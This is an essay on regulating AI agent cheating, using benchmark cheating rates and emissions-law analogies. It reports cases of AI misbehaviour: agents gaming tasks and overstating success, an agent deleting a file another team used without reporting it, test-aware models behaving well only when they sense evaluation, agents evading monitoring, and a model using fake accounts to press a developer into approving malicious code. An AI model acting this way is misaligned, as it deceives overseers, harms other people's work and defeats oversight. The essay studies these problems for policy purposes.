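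Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. The closest thing to a common measure so far is for cheating, a milder problem.

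### A floor built from cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, and it covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these rates among others:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
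|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Suppose a regulator used the rates the way US air law treats a category of fewer than 30 plants, where the average of the best five sets the floor. This is purely an illustration, and nobody has proposed such a rule. If these were the only models, the best five would be all of them:

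(0.8 + 4.1 + 8.0 + 50.9 + 62.8) ÷ 5 = 25.3%

Gemini 4 Neon could cheat three times as often and still comply. The five rates have a standard deviation of 29.2 points, so with EPA's allowance for variability and three runs averaged in each compliance check, the limit would be about 105%, which no model could exceed.

If the regulator counts all 20 models, OpenAI's four best and Anthropic's best make up the top five, and their average lies somewhere between 1.5% and 2.9%. The limit becomes about ten times stricter although no model has changed. This version also lets one company largely determine the limit. Power plants are separate installations, but a developer can release several small variants of a well-behaved model, fill the top five with them and lower the limit to a level its rivals fail to meet.

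The choice of scenarios matters just as much. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4.0%. The gap between Astra and Fable could therefore be due to a single scenario. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so under a limit of 2% that model could pass or fail by luck. The test also includes behavior that not everyone would call cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and filed no report.

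Other tests rank the developers differently. Google's newest models were among the best in Gray Swan's own results on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Earlier in 2026, AISI looked for cheating in cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that AISI found rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% to 9.1% for two Anthropic models. Those were older models, so the two tests don't contradict each other, but a minimum standard based on AISI's tasks would have favoured Anthropic.

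A small change in the setting can shift cheating rates more than any difference between companies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Developers increasingly run agents in teams, so a limit based on tests of single agents might mean little in practice.

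Test awareness is harder to correct for. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

A model that cheated in 8% of real tasks but recognised 90% of tests, and never cheated in those, would score 0.8%. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's score, but it could. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, Astra showed more signs than earlier models of knowing that it was being evaluated. There is a similar dispute about Anthropic's newer models, which behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. During a British government test, Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether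 better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement.

A legal limit would also give developers a reason to train for the test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which helps, but a developer can write similar ones. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Better test design can fix a narrower problem, which is that the judges who decide what counts as a cheat are unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one.

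Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road, and the AI equivalent is to sample real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from Transluce, where Steinhardt works, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained severe overstatements of success, and about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. Real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. A regulator that wanted this evidence routinely would need access to customers' sessions, which raises privacy problems, and it would still count only the misconduct that the reviewing software detected. NIST gives a similar warning about its own counts of cheating.

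### Three rules from the same evidence

Imagine that researchers have completed the checklist for a monitor that reads an agent's actions and stops it when it cheats. On models from three developers it cut cheating from 8% of runs to 2%, with 1% compute overhead. A regulator could turn these invented results into at least three rules:

| Text of the rule | What an inspector checks | Main weakness |
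|---|---|---|
| "A developer must run this monitor on every agent session and stop any session it flags." | Whether the monitor is running | The monitor may become obsolete |
| "In the regulator's test, an agent must cheat in no more than 3% of runs." | The test result | The agent may behave differently elsewhere |
| "A developer must publish its agent's cheating rate in the regulator's test, its safeguards and their cost." | Whether the figures are true | No rate is too high |

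A rule that names a specific monitor is the easiest kind to follow and inspect, but a company could install the required version, never maintain it, and still comply. Naming a specific method works better for practices that require few resources, are unlikely to be superseded and are hard to replace with a test, such as not penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning.

The 3% limit doesn't prescribe a method, and it makes the test much more important. Even the sample size becomes a legal question. If an agent's true cheating rate is 2%, it takes about 750 independent runs for the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval to fall to 3%. Gray Swan's repeated runs of 25 scenarios aren't independent, because an agent that cheats once in a scenario is likely to cheat in it again.

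Disclosure rules require the least rigorous evidence. They can start while the test is still flawed, and they give the regulator results from many developers, which it would need to set a minimum standard later. Because of the ratchet effect, in which good results lead to stricter standards, developers will have reason to look mediocre. The regulator should therefore run the test itself or choose who does, and also collect some results from ordinary use.

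The present evidence probably supports no more than a disclosure requirement for cheating. A limit on test results looks more defensible for misuse, because an evaluator can see directly whether an attacker extracted the forbidden information, and detecting the test gives the model no advantage.

### Lock-in, and minimums that become the norm

A rule that follows an early demonstration may end up requiring whichever method was demonstrated first. CARB avoided the obvious form of this problem by setting a limit that didn't mention cylinder deactivation or a second catalyst, so manufacturers were free to meet it with a better method. A regulator that wants to name a technique can add an equivalence clause, as Ofcom's codes do, and a date on which the requirement lapses unless renewed.

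Lock-in also affects the test, though less obviously. Once a cheating score decides who may sell a model, developers will direct their research at whatever the score measures, and they will get no credit for a method that prevents some subtler failure. Equivalence clauses don't solve this problem, but replacing part of the test each year would help, though it would make results harder to compare over time.

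Companies may also treat a minimum as a target. A developer at 0.8% that faces a limit of 3% might spend less on the problem. For trucks, California addressed this with the optional standard that the natural gas engine met, which came with funding. Energize Innovation lists several state and local programmes that helped fleets buy the cleaner engine years before anyone had to. Governments buy a lot of AI and could similarly prefer suppliers that beat the minimum by a stated margin. This would also weaken the incentive to hide progress, because a company that revealed a better result would get a contract before facing a stricter rule.

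### Who pays the evaluators

Most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. METR, for example, discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, that professional rules would disqualify an accountant with comparable ties, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever access it grants.

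The argument about access is the stronger one. METR published a critical review that Anthropic could have vetoed but didn't. That is somewhat reassuring, but a legal duty can't depend on a company's voluntary restraint. A statute could guarantee access, let the regulator choose the evaluator, and require developers to pay into a common fund. The social ties would take longer to loosen because the field is small.

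Conflicts of interest can also favour regulation. Makers of catalysts and other emission controls supplied parts for the California engine, and a stricter limit would bring them business. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and would presumably gain from a rule that required testing. Researchers who invent a safeguard want it to work. Disclosing these interests helps a little, but a result that a hostile team can reproduce is better protection, which is why replication on the checklist excludes the inventors' help.

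### When asking for evidence becomes a way to wait

A lobbyist could also cite the nine items as reasons to delay regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns about this tactic. It describes how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay rules, and argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. AI companies also control much of the access that researchers need, so a government that waits for proof rewards the companies best able to withhold it.

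*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) argues that evidence should guide AI policy, and that policy should help generate this evidence instead of waiting for it. The paper recommends testing before release, more disclosure by companies, protection for outside researchers, and monitoring of harms after release. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose 15 regulatory goals with much the same purpose and call the approach "evidence-seeking".

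The remaining disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest and concerns the standard of proof for duties that restrict what a company may do. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell say that duties about process, such as keeping records or admitting auditors, need much less evidence because they impose little burden if the risk turns out to be small. On that view, it makes no sense to demand the full checklist before requiring a developer to report its cheating rate, though it makes more sense to do so before banning every model that scores above 3%.

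California's diesel engine programme shows how long regulation can take when it waits for a demonstration. The programme began in 2014, the board voted in 2020, and the first stricter limit applied to 2024 models. Ten years was tolerable for diesel engines, which change slowly, but in the same time AI went from systems that could barely hold a conversation to ones that do days of skilled work. A legislature that wants a demonstration first can still set the date on which the regulator must decide, and specify what rule applies if the evidence hasn't arrived by then. A strict default avoids the weakness of California's 1960 law, which rewarded carmakers for keeping quiet about their progress.
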